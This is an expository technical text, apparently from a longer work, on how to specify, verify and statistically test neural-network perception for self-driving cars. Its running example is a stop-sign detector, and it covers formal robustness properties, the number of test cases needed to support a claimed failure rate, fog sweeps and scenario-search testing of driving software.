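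The five grids hold 252 situations in total, whereas combining the groups would give about 80 million. But because scratches and light belong to different groups, no grid includes a scratched lens in low light. The method also excludes faults that only drop frames, since these do not alter the image. If a camera drops half its frames, a stop-sign detector can still meet a limit of 95% of frames, even though it has half as many chances to register a sign. Shahbeigi and colleagues present their work as a position paper with expert judgements that are only illustrative, and they leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work.

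### Requirements as formal properties

In symbols, a formal property links a set *X* of inputs to a set *Y* of permitted outputs:

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad f(x) \in Y$$

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write a formal property as a condition on the inputs that implies a condition on the outputs. Both are usually linear conditions, such as upper and lower bounds.

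Properties are easiest to write when the inputs are a few meaningful numbers. Take a network that predicts a car's stopping distance *f(v, c)* in metres from its speed *v* and the road conditions *c*. An *output-range property* keeps the prediction within sensible bounds:

$$\text{for every } v \in [19, 20] \text{ and } c \in C: \quad 25 \le f(v, c) \le 150$$

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop even when braking hard at 8 m/s², so predicting a shorter stopping distance would be dangerous. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, which a linear property cannot express. Verifiers can instead divide the speeds into short intervals and write one linear property for each.

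A *monotonicity property* requires that the predicted distance never shrinks as speed rises:

$$\text{for every } v \le v' \text{ and } c \in C: \quad f(v, c) \le f(v', c)$$

This requirement is weak on its own, because a network that predicts ten metres at every speed satisfies it. It also compares two runs of the network, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB, the standard language for such properties, can refer to only one network at a time. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes getting around this limit by merging several networks and part of the specification into one new network.

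Verifiers can also compare a network with a smaller version made to run on a car's computer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines two networks as equivalent on a set of inputs *X* if they choose the same class for every input in *X*. If verifiers can prove this, the smaller network can safely replace the larger one for those inputs.

For images, the usual property is *local robustness*. It takes one image *x₀* and requires the same answer for every image within a distance *ε*:

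$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon: \quad f(x) = f(x_0)$$

The distance may be, for example, the largest change in any pixel. Here *X* is the set of all images within that distance of *x₀*, and *Y* contains only the original answer. A model that answers "no sign" to every image is perfectly robust, so the property is informative only if the original answer is correct.

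Verifiers can also make mistakes when they write the property for a proof tool. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image with ten possible classes. The user also has to negate the property by hand, because the tool searches for an input that violates it. An error in this step could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. In early 2025, VNN-LIB had no formal definition of what its expressions meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) aims to supply one, but the file format that holds the networks still lacks a formal definition.

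The input set may also be wider than intended. A yes-or-no input, such as whether the wipers are on, reaches the network as 1 or 0. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers commonly allow every value in between because this takes less computation to check. A proof still holds for 0 and 1, but a counterexample with the wipers at 0.4 is useless because that input can't occur.

### Requirements that no formula captures

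None of these properties expresses SR1, because the set *X* would have to contain every image with a stop sign within 80 metres, and no formula separates those images from all others.

Verifiers usually prove local robustness in small regions around images they already have, rather than proving the requirement itself. Hawkins and colleagues show how much of the requirement this can miss. Suppose a proof establishes that a network's answer for one image stays the same as long as the pixel values change by less than 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives little assurance about rain, because a bright streak can change the pixels it crosses by far more than 0.06, which puts the rainy image outside the proven set. The set also contains many faint speckle patterns that no weather produces. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, similarly consider robustness to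 image contrast less meaningful for a self-driving car than robustness to weather.

AMLAS requires a written justification that the formal properties adequately represent the safety requirement. It is hard to see how one could justify using a bound on pixel changes to represent a requirement about rain.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) suggest defining stop signs with a second "specification network", *g*, trained to recognise them. The property is then that if *g(x)* is "yes", *f(x)* must be "decelerate". They propose training *g* on different data from *f* to avoid shared errors, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks as references. Their prototype verified properties of this kind on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits. The proof covers only the signs that *g* recognises, so if *g* misses snow-covered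 signs, the property does not require the car to brake for them. A larger *g* might make fewer such errors, but the proof tool has to analyse both networks at once, which limits how large *g* can be.

### Stating disturbances in physical terms

A more direct reply to the rain problem is to replace the pixel bound with a description of the disturbance. Let *r(x₀, θ)* be the image *x₀* after a disturbance with physical settings *θ*, such as the density of the rain. The input set becomes:

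$$X = \{\, r(x_0, \theta) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

The verifiers then choose the range *Θ* to match the operating domain. Paterson and colleagues do this when they look for the level of fog at which the detector fails. For rain, *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) uses six settings: the drops' brightness, density, length, width and direction, and the amount of blur. A safety engineer can discuss these settings with a meteorologist, but would struggle to discuss a bound on pixel values.

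The approach assumes that the formula produces images like those the camera would record, which is most plausible for geometry. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives an exact formula for calculating pixel values from the camera's position and angle, and uses it to verify networks against camera movement. The method revealed weaknesses in standard benchmark networks and in a classifier that recognises runways. Weather is harder to model because real rain also wets the road, darkens the sky and leaves drops on the lens, and a proof about drawn streaks does not cover these effects. Testers could check the rain formula by photographing the same signs in dry weather and in measured rain, then comparing the detector's outputs on real and artificial rain.

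Some disturbances have no usable formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives variation in snow as an example and uses a generative model, a network trained on examples to produce altered images, as the specification. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a related idea to brightness and motion blur in a driving network. This brings back the problem of incomplete data, because a generator trained only on light snow cannot specify a blizzard. Whether people or a network define the disturbance, a proof that starts from a photograph *x₀* covers only variations of that photograph, so it does not cover a sign that nobody photographed.

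Another approach, the *perception contract*, avoids describing images by listing the outputs that the perception model may give for each true state of the world (*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, 2026). For the stop-sign detector, the contract might allow any reported distance within 1.2 metres of the true one. Engineers can then try to prove that the car stops in time for every report within those limits. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and the contracts can support proofs, for example that a car does not leave its lane.

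The contract makes the requirement precise without a mathematical definition of a stop sign, and it limits the proof to braking and steering, where the mathematics is manageable. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) similarly separates an automated braking system into a learnt pedestrian detector and a braking controller with fixed logic, and states its safety requirements in a form that engineers can check in a simulator. But a proof about the braking gives little assurance if the detector's reports fall outside the contract, and for camera images, testers mostly have to measure how often that happens by counting violations in tests.

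## How many test cases support a claimed failure rate

Counting violations gives a failure rate for the cases tested, but a safety requirement concerns cases the detector has not yet processed. The number of test cases and how the testers chose them determine how well the count supports a claim about those new cases.

### When every case passes

Suppose the detector fails on a proportion *p* of the cases it will meet in use. A case drawn at random from that use passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the testers draw *n* such cases, and the outcomes are statistically independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector with a failure rate of *p* or more has at most this chance of a clean result. Testers reject such a rate at 95% confidence when the chance is no greater than one in twenty:

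$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 test cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. For small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same number.

The earlier example allowed the car to miss one stop sign in 5,000. To support that figure, the testers must test the car on 14,978 signs without a miss. If the car meets 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles, that is about 300,000 miles of ordinary driving. Supporting a limit of 5% requires only 59 cases without a miss.

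The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose true failure rate is at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a detector that passed has a failure rate below the limit, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

### When some cases fail

If *k* of the *n* cases fail, the exact upper bound *p*ᵤ is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

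$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_u^{\,i}\,(1-p_u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One failure in 2,995 cases raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The testers need about 4,740 cases to support the original claim despite one failure.

A test that allows no failures is cheap, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails on 1 case in 2,000 is twice as good as a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases. Allowing some failures in a longer test improves its chances without making the test easier for a bad detector:

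| Failures allowed | Cases needed to reject 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a detector failing on 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 2,995 cases and extend the test to 4,740 only after a first failure, a detector that fails on exactly 1 case in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

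### The cost of dividing the operating domain

If a limit applies to each condition separately, each condition needs its own sample. Four factors with four levels each give 256 combinations, which need 766,720 test cases at 2,995 per combination. The York grid of 1,728 combinations would need nearly 5.2 million.

Even an excellent detector will probably fail somewhere in a test that long. Suppose its failure rate is 1 in 100,000 in every combination, a hundred times lower than the limit. The testers should still expect seven or eight failures among the 766,720 cases, and the chance of none is about 1 in 2,000.

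The opposite error can occur if the testers approve the detector only for the combinations it passed. A detector that fails on 1 case in 1,000 everywhere will pass about 13 of the 256 combinations by chance, and the testers will approve it for those 13. Requiring a pass in every combination prevents this but has the drawback just described.

The obvious compromise is a looser limit for each combination. A limit of 1% requires 299 test cases without a failure in each combination, or 76,544 in total, which a large project could plausibly collect. The safety engineers, who know how often the car will drive on a foggy road at dusk, must then decide whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable in those conditions.

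### From a hard test set to ordinary driving

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Verification data do not, because testers deliberately collect difficult cases.

Suppose fog makes up half of the verification set but only 5% of driving, and the detector fails on 8% of the cases in fog and 0.5% of the others. The failure rate on the set is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 4.25%. In use, the rate would be 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.875%, about a fifth as high. The set can also understate the failure rate if it contains too few cases of a condition in which the detector fails more often.

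To correct for the mix, testers weight the failure rate measured in each condition *c* by that condition's share of use, *w_c*:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{use}} = \sum_c w_c\, \hat{p}_c$$

This works only if the shares are right. If fog makes up 10% of driving, the rate in use is 1.25% instead of 0.875%. The set must also include every condition that occurs in use, since reweighting can't account for a condition with no cases. The hardest assumption to meet is that the cases within each condition are typical of it. If the testers picked the thickest fog and the most faded signs, their 8% overstates the failure rate in ordinary fog, and the reweighted rate is too high as well. A practical answer is to collect two sets, a random one for estimating the rate and a hard one for finding failures.

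The hard cases also add little precision to the overall estimate. With 5,000 cases in fog and 5,000 in other weather, the reweighted estimate is 0.875%, plus or minus about 0.19 percentage points. Because the cases outside fog represent 95% of the driving, they contribute about 96% of the variance, and photographing more fog would hardly narrow the margin.

### Correlated frames, wrong labels and changed conditions

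Video makes it easy to overstate *n*. At 120 frames per approach, 2,995 frames come from only about 25 signs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 25 signs provide little more than 25 independent results. If the model misses none of the 25, testers can rule out only a miss rate above 11%. They should therefore count signs rather than frames, and score each approach as one pass or failure. Signs filmed on the same foggy morning may still fail together, in which case it is safer to count the whole recording as one result.

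*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for dependence between tests by considering two unknowns, the probability that a run of the software fails and the probability that it fails when the previous run did. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but a failure follows another failure 90% of the time. Failures then come in clusters of ten on average, so clusters begin only a tenth as often as isolated failures would. The testers therefore need about 29,900 failure-free cases instead of 2,995.

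Wrong labels can make the failure count too high or too low. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail on about 15 of 2,995 cases. Signs that both the labellers and the detector overlook are more dangerous because they hide real failures. If only half of the real failures show up against the labels, the testers need 5,990 cases with no apparent failures to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Engineers naturally recheck the labels of apparent failures, but unless they also recheck a random sample of apparent passes, they remove only the errors that count against the detector.

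In some cases, nobody can observe the right answer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, that does not show braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct from the log what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on how they model the other road users. Salako and Muhammad leave the uncertainty in the resulting labels out of their statistics.

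Salako and Muhammad examine logs that record when the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They show that assessors who use such a log may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if they make pessimistic assumptions to compensate.

A test result also applies only to the model and the conditions tested. Results from a summer in Spain, for example, do not cover a retrained detector or a winter in Norway. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires that the inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development. They examine monitors that detect departures from that distribution while the system runs.

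### Failure rates too low to test

The number of test cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the claimed failure rate, which makes some claims impossible to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the classic statement of this problem. Software that controls an aircraft may need a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 inputs during the flight. The chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure probability per input, so *p* can be no higher than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

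The mean time between failures is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure provides very little information about the rate.

To get around this, Butler and Finelli consider fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. They also consider running the tests faster than real time, which helps with systems that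 receive an input once a day or once a month but helps little with flight controls, which receive at least ten a second.

Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs, so the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the probability of a joint failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input. At one input a second, that gives about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could lie anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

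A long test without joint failures doesn't show that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. The engineers could test for a century without seeing a joint failure, assume independence, and calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute a model of joint failures but can never confirm one at such low rates.

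Their argument does not rule out testing for less demanding failure rates. They call anything between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour moderate reliability. If the car in the stop-sign example averages 30 mph, its limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, which a large test could check. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Testing becomes difficult again when the claim is about deaths per mile for the whole car.

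### Adding prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a model's likely failure rate before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor uses this knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the initial probabilities, and an assessor who chooses them for mathematical convenience may introduce assumptions that nobody can defend.

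Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a confidence *a* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *p₀*, along with a floor below which no rate is credible. Many sets of initial probabilities fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After *n* cases without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, for a *p* above the goal, is at least:

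$$\frac{a\,(1-p_0)^n}{a\,(1-p_0)^n + (1-a)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose that before testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the stop-sign detector fails on no more than 1 case in 100,000. Then about 755 failure-free test cases, instead of 2,995, are enough to claim with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10%, about 5,190 are needed.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road deaths. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is as safe as those drivers. Under the method, someone who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while someone who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

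The method assumes nothing beyond the stated belief, so no number of failure-free miles can support a rate below the engineering goal. When failures occur, it also requires many more miles than the other statistical methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. After 43 deaths, supporting a rate of 0.87 per 100 million miles takes about 79 billion miles with this method and 5 to 6.4 billion with the others.

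They also calculate how many more miles a car needs when it moves to another city. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that it will be at least as safe in the second, it needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. This is because the assessor's strong confidence in the engineering goal applied to the first city, and extending it to the second depends on the weaker belief that the two are alike. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

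The argument therefore depends on where the initial 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and on the verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. A new neural network has little such record, so 90% might be defensible for a car with a well-verified emergency brake but would be hard to defend for the stop-sign detector alone.

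### Sampling rare conditions and adding redundancy

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by concentrating them where failures are likely. The testers draw cases *xᵢ* from a distribution *s* that favours difficult conditions, and weight each failure by how much more or less common such a case is in use, whose distribution is *u*:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,\text{fail}(x_i)$$

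Here fail(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the detector fails and 0 otherwise. The formula extends the reweighting by condition to individual cases. Suppose the detector fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road, which happens on 1 approach in 10,000. If it misses 10% of the signs in those conditions, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a random test would need about ten million approaches to produce 100 failures. A test run only in low sun on wet roads would produce about as many in a thousand approaches.

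Reducing the number of test cases this way depends on knowing how common these conditions are and where the failures occur. If the detector also misses signs with stickers on them, and the testers never sample any, the estimated failure rate will be too low and the results won't show the error. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods that speed up the search for rare events typically need detailed data or a validated simulation.

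Redundancy lowers the reliability that testers have to demonstrate for each component. Butler and Finelli's objection applies to components that fail for the same reasons, as two networks trained on the same photographs probably would. A map of known stop signs fails for different reasons, for example because a sign was put up last week, but a snowstorm that hides the sign and disturbs the positioning system could still cause both the network and the map to fail.

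A stronger argument is possible when one of two channels is simple enough to be free of faults. If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one contains any fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most about 1 in 10 million. This calculation does not assume that the channels fail independently, because the simple channel either contains a fault or does not, whatever the demand. The difficult part is justifying the 1 in 1,000 figure, which rests on proof and engineering judgement.

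Redundancy probably matters most for machine learning. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full report of the two-year MLEAP project, describes railway and automotive examples in which the models fell far short of the safety objectives. The suggested remedies include combining different models, letting a model decline to answer, and using several successive observations, as the decision component does with video frames.

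### Guarantees from learning theory

A generalisation bound would limit the failure rate on new cases by calculation from the training results. In a simple version, the developers choose a model from a fixed set *H* of possible models, using *m* independent training cases. With 95% confidence:

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on training cases} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln 20}{2m}}$$

The term ln |*H*| is the penalty for choosing among many models, since one of them may fit the training cases by luck. A network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each is one of 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so with a million training cases the margin is about 10.5 percentage points. With the same number of cases, a network with a million such parameters has a margin of 333 points, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. If the developers could compress the large network to 20,000 bits without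 changing its answers, the margin would be about 8 points.

The first project by EASA and Daedalean classified such bounds. MLEAP's contractors updated the classification and tested the bounds on a set of clothing images and on aviation tasks. According to the project's executive summary, EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters even correlate negatively with generalisation. The contractors warn that the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, and recommend supplementing them with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

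Testing on independent data avoids most of the penalty. The testers examine one finished model, and their data played no part in choosing it, so |*H*| is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With 10,000 independent test cases, the same formula gives a margin of about 1.2 points. The exact binomial bound is tighter when failures are rare. If all 10,000 cases pass, it puts the failure rate below 0.03%.

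## Finding the conditions under which a model fails

Independent testers look for a model's performance limits as well as counting its failures, because a failure rate does not show under which conditions the model fails. For example, a carmaker can keep its cars off foggy roads, but only if someone has worked out how much fog the stop-sign detector can work in.

### Raising one disturbance at a time

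The simplest way to find a limit is a sweep. Testers start with labelled images, a formula that adds one kind of disturbance at an adjustable level, and a required minimum score. They raise the level in steps, score the model at each one, and record the level at which the score drops below the minimum.

Paterson and colleagues sweep fog in the stop-sign example because it is particularly hard on the car's sensors. They want to show that the detector is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a highly competent human driver. For this they use a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues introduced in *DeepCert* (2021). It mixes the value *x* of every pixel with the colour *C* of the haze:

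$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

At a fog level *ε* of 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.5 it has lost half its contrast, and at 1 it is all haze. In Paterson and colleagues' plot, the detector's mean average precision falls below the 0.90 that MLR1 requires once *ε* exceeds 0.5. They call the plot illustrative, so 0.5 is not a measured limit of any real detector. They use it to show that the team can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement if the fog in normal operation never reaches the limit.

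DeepCert can also find a separate limit for each image by binary search. It first tries a level of 0.5. It then tries 0.75 if the model still gives the right answer and 0.25 if it doesn't, halving the interval each time. Nine trials narrow the limit to within 0.002. The image just beyond the limit is a counterexample that an engineer can compare with real fog.

In small-scale experiments, Paterson, Wu and colleagues trained six networks to tell apart seven German speed-limit signs in 32 × 32 pixel images. The most accurate network got 98.8% of the clear images right and the runner-up 98.4%, but the runner-up did better above a haze level of about 0.7. Among the four simpler networks, the one that did best on clear images lost its lead even at low levels of haze. The ranking changed again when the researchers altered the contrast instead. A team that chooses its model by its accuracy on clear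 images may therefore choose the wrong one for a foggy region.

The two best networks both classified a picture of solid haze as the same one of the seven speed limits. This made their recognition of that limit appear almost unaffected by haze. Testers of the stop-sign detector should therefore also test scenes without signs across a range of fog levels, to check that fog does not produce false detections.

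Binary search can also miss a limit, because it assumes that once a model starts to fail, it fails at every higher level. One network misclassified an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, at a haze level of 0.0723, classified it correctly again by 0.18, and misclassified it again at 0.365. The search returned 0.365 because it tried 0.5, where the network was wrong, then 0.25, where it was right, and so tested nothing below 0.25. A formal verification tool, which covers the whole range instead of single levels, found the failure at 0.0723. The two methods agreed on the 30 traffic-sign images that the researchers checked with both. Testing at evenly spaced levels 0.05 apart would also have caught the early failure, but would have taken about 20 trials instead of nine.

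The same experiments give another reason not to use pixel bounds to measure robustness to weather. For one speed sign, the smallest change in pixel values that could fool either of two networks was 0.002, but one network withstood haze up to a level of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

### What a fog level means on a road

Paterson, Wu and colleagues describe *ε* as a proxy for the density of the haze. A safety engineer needs it in metres of visibility. Koschmieder's law, the standard physical model of contrast in fog, supplies a conversion. As light from an object crosses the fog, it fades exponentially with distance, and light scattered by the fog takes its place. If *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, the fog level for an object at distance *d* is:

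$$\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-3d/V}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The formula gives these values:

| Visibility | Fog level for a sign 80 m away | Distance at which the fog level is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |

A detector with a limit of 0.5 would start failing to recognise signs 80 metres away once visibility fell below about 350 metres. That is not especially thick fog, since meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. At 200 metres' visibility, the detector would first recognise a sign 46 metres away, but the car in the earlier example needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The car would have to slow to about 14 metres per second (31 mph) to stop in time and still give the decision component 1.5 seconds to register the sign.

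The haze formula is also a simplification because it applies one haze level to the whole picture. Under Koschmieder's law, the effect of fog increases with distance, so the kerb beside the car stays clear while the trees behind the sign vanish. A more realistic sweep would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

Testers can check the conversion by filming a black-and-white board at a known distance, next to an instrument that measures visibility. The board's contrast in fog, divided by its contrast in clear air, should equal 1 − *ε*. Testers should use the car's own camera and image processing, since software that brightens dull pictures would change the result.

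### Sampling again around a failure

A few test points can mislead even along a single line, as the network that fails, recovers and fails again shows. The problem is worse with several inputs. For example, the stopping-distance network from Hawkins and colleagues was safe at all but three points on a grid of three weather inputs.

Suppose the grid has ten values of each of the three inputs, or 1,000 points, and the network fails at three of them. That 0.3% is not an estimate of how often the network would fail on the road, because a grid is not a random sample of the weather. Advising the carmaker to avoid those three points would be little help, because the car will hardly ever meet exactly those values. Testers need to know how far the unsafe conditions extend around each failure, which the grid results don't show. A grid point in the interior touches eight of the 729 cells between the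 points. The three unsafe regions could take up about 3% of the operating domain if each fills most of its eight cells, or almost none of it if each extends only slightly beyond the failed point.

The testers therefore have to sample again. Halving the spacing around one failure gives 26 new points. If these are all safe, the unsafe region is probably small, and a binary search outwards along each of the six directions can locate its edge to within 1/64 of the original spacing. This takes six trials per direction, or 36 in all. If some of the new points are unsafe, the search has to start further out.

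The testers might find that the predictions are unsafe between −1 and 2 °C in heavy rain. Engineers can act on this, because rain freezes on the road at about that temperature and the training data may contain few such days. The testers should also try random points in cells where no corner failed, because a network with three known failures on the grid may well have others between the grid points. All this takes seconds for a network with three numerical inputs, but a camera-based detector needs a new photograph or an artificial image for each new point.

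### Testing combinations of conditions

A sign detector may cope with fog alone and with glare alone but fail when they occur together. If testers vary fog, rain, glare and the distance to the sign, each at four levels, there are 256 possible combinations. Any two factors have only 16 combinations, and 16 well-chosen tests can cover all of them for every pair of factors. Each cell below is one test. The letter shows the glare (A for none, and B, C and D for three angles of the sun), and the number shows the distance to the sign in metres.

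| | No rain | Low rain | Medium rain | High rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | A, 20 | B, 40 | C, 60 | D, 80 |
| Low fog | B, 60 | A, 80 | D, 20 | C, 40 |
| Medium fog | C, 80 | D, 60 | A, 40 | B, 20 |
| High fog | D, 40 | C, 20 | B, 80 | A, 60 |

Every row and column contains each letter and each distance once, and each letter appears with each distance once. The four factors have 96 pairs of levels, and each test covers six, so the 16 tests cover every pair exactly once. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. The York grid for the stop-sign detector has six factors and 1,728 combinations, but 20 tests are enough to cover every pair.

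To run the plan, the testers collect or create images for each cell, score the detector on them and list the cells in which it falls short. They then need to find the cause of each failure. If the detector misses signs at 80 metres in high fog, medium rain and glare B, the cause could be any one of those conditions or any pair of them. The testers can usually identify it by changing one factor at a time.

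Covering pairs leaves most combinations of three conditions untested. The plan above covers only 64 of the 256 combinations of three levels. For example, it never tests high fog at 80 metres with glare D. Covering all 256 would take at least 64 tests. The hard cases that Paterson and colleagues add for the stop-sign detector on expert advice include fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together, so a plan for pairs should supplement such cases, not replace them. Passing in 16 cells also does not support a claimed failure rate for the other 240 cells.

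### Searching for the worst case

Sweeps and combination plans set the tests in advance, whereas a guided search uses each result to choose the next test, moving towards inputs on which the model does worse.

The best-known guided searches are adversarial attacks, which look for a small change to an image that makes a model give a wrong answer. The testers need an image *x₀*, its correct label *y*, a limit on how far any pixel may change and, for the most efficient attacks, the network's parameters. From the parameters they calculate how the training loss *L* would respond to a change in each pixel. They then move every pixel a small step *α* in the direction that increases the loss, and repeat:

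$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

Π moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. Testers without access to the parameters can estimate the direction by submitting many slightly different images, which takes far longer.

A successful attack produces a counterexample. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and only a proof over the whole input set can rule that out. Many counterexamples are faint speckle that weather would not produce, so testers may prefer to search over physical settings, such as the height of the sun or the position of a sticker on a sign.

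The EASA MLEAP project sorts disturbances of images into levels, from single pixels up to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. Altering a photograph cannot show what happens when a lorry pulls out and hides the sign for two seconds. To test that, testers need a sequence of events in which the car reacts to what it detects. They usually build this in a simulator and let a program vary the events. For the stop-sign detector, the program could search for the approach that produces the fewest detections while the car still has room to brake.

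Such a search can get stuck on one kind of failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, trace this to the usual practice of scoring scenarios by how close the vehicles come to each other. The search finds one near-collision and then keeps producing variants of it. Their program instead searches first for conflicts, situations in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. It keeps a set of scenarios, each listing the other vehicles' speeds and lane changes second by second. It alters and recombines them, for example by speeding up a vehicle that would arrive too late to be in the way, and favours those with the most conflicts. After five rounds, it takes the scenario with the most conflicts and spends five more rounds trying to turn them into collisions.

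Chen and colleagues tested version 7.0 of Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, on a straight road in a simulated San Francisco with two other vehicles. They ran their program three times, for 1,600 search steps each, and counted only collisions that Apollo caused. They compared it with two earlier programs, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT. These are the averages:

| Search program | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to the first collision |
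|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |

The new program took about five search steps per collision on a single PC with a consumer graphics card. AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions but fewer than half as many types, so the number of failures alone is a poor measure of a search. When Chen and colleagues left out the search for conflicts and altered the scenarios at random, they found 123 collisions of four types.

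The program found a collision in about one step in five because its search was directed towards them. None of these figures is therefore a failure rate, and Apollo would not crash on one drive in five.

Near misses can also serve as starting points for finding failures. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, predict where the car could be a moment later, flag situations that might have ended badly, and test small variations of each. In the CARLA driving simulator, their method exposed 128.7% more failures than random search and worked about 2.5 times as fast. It exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure-prediction method.

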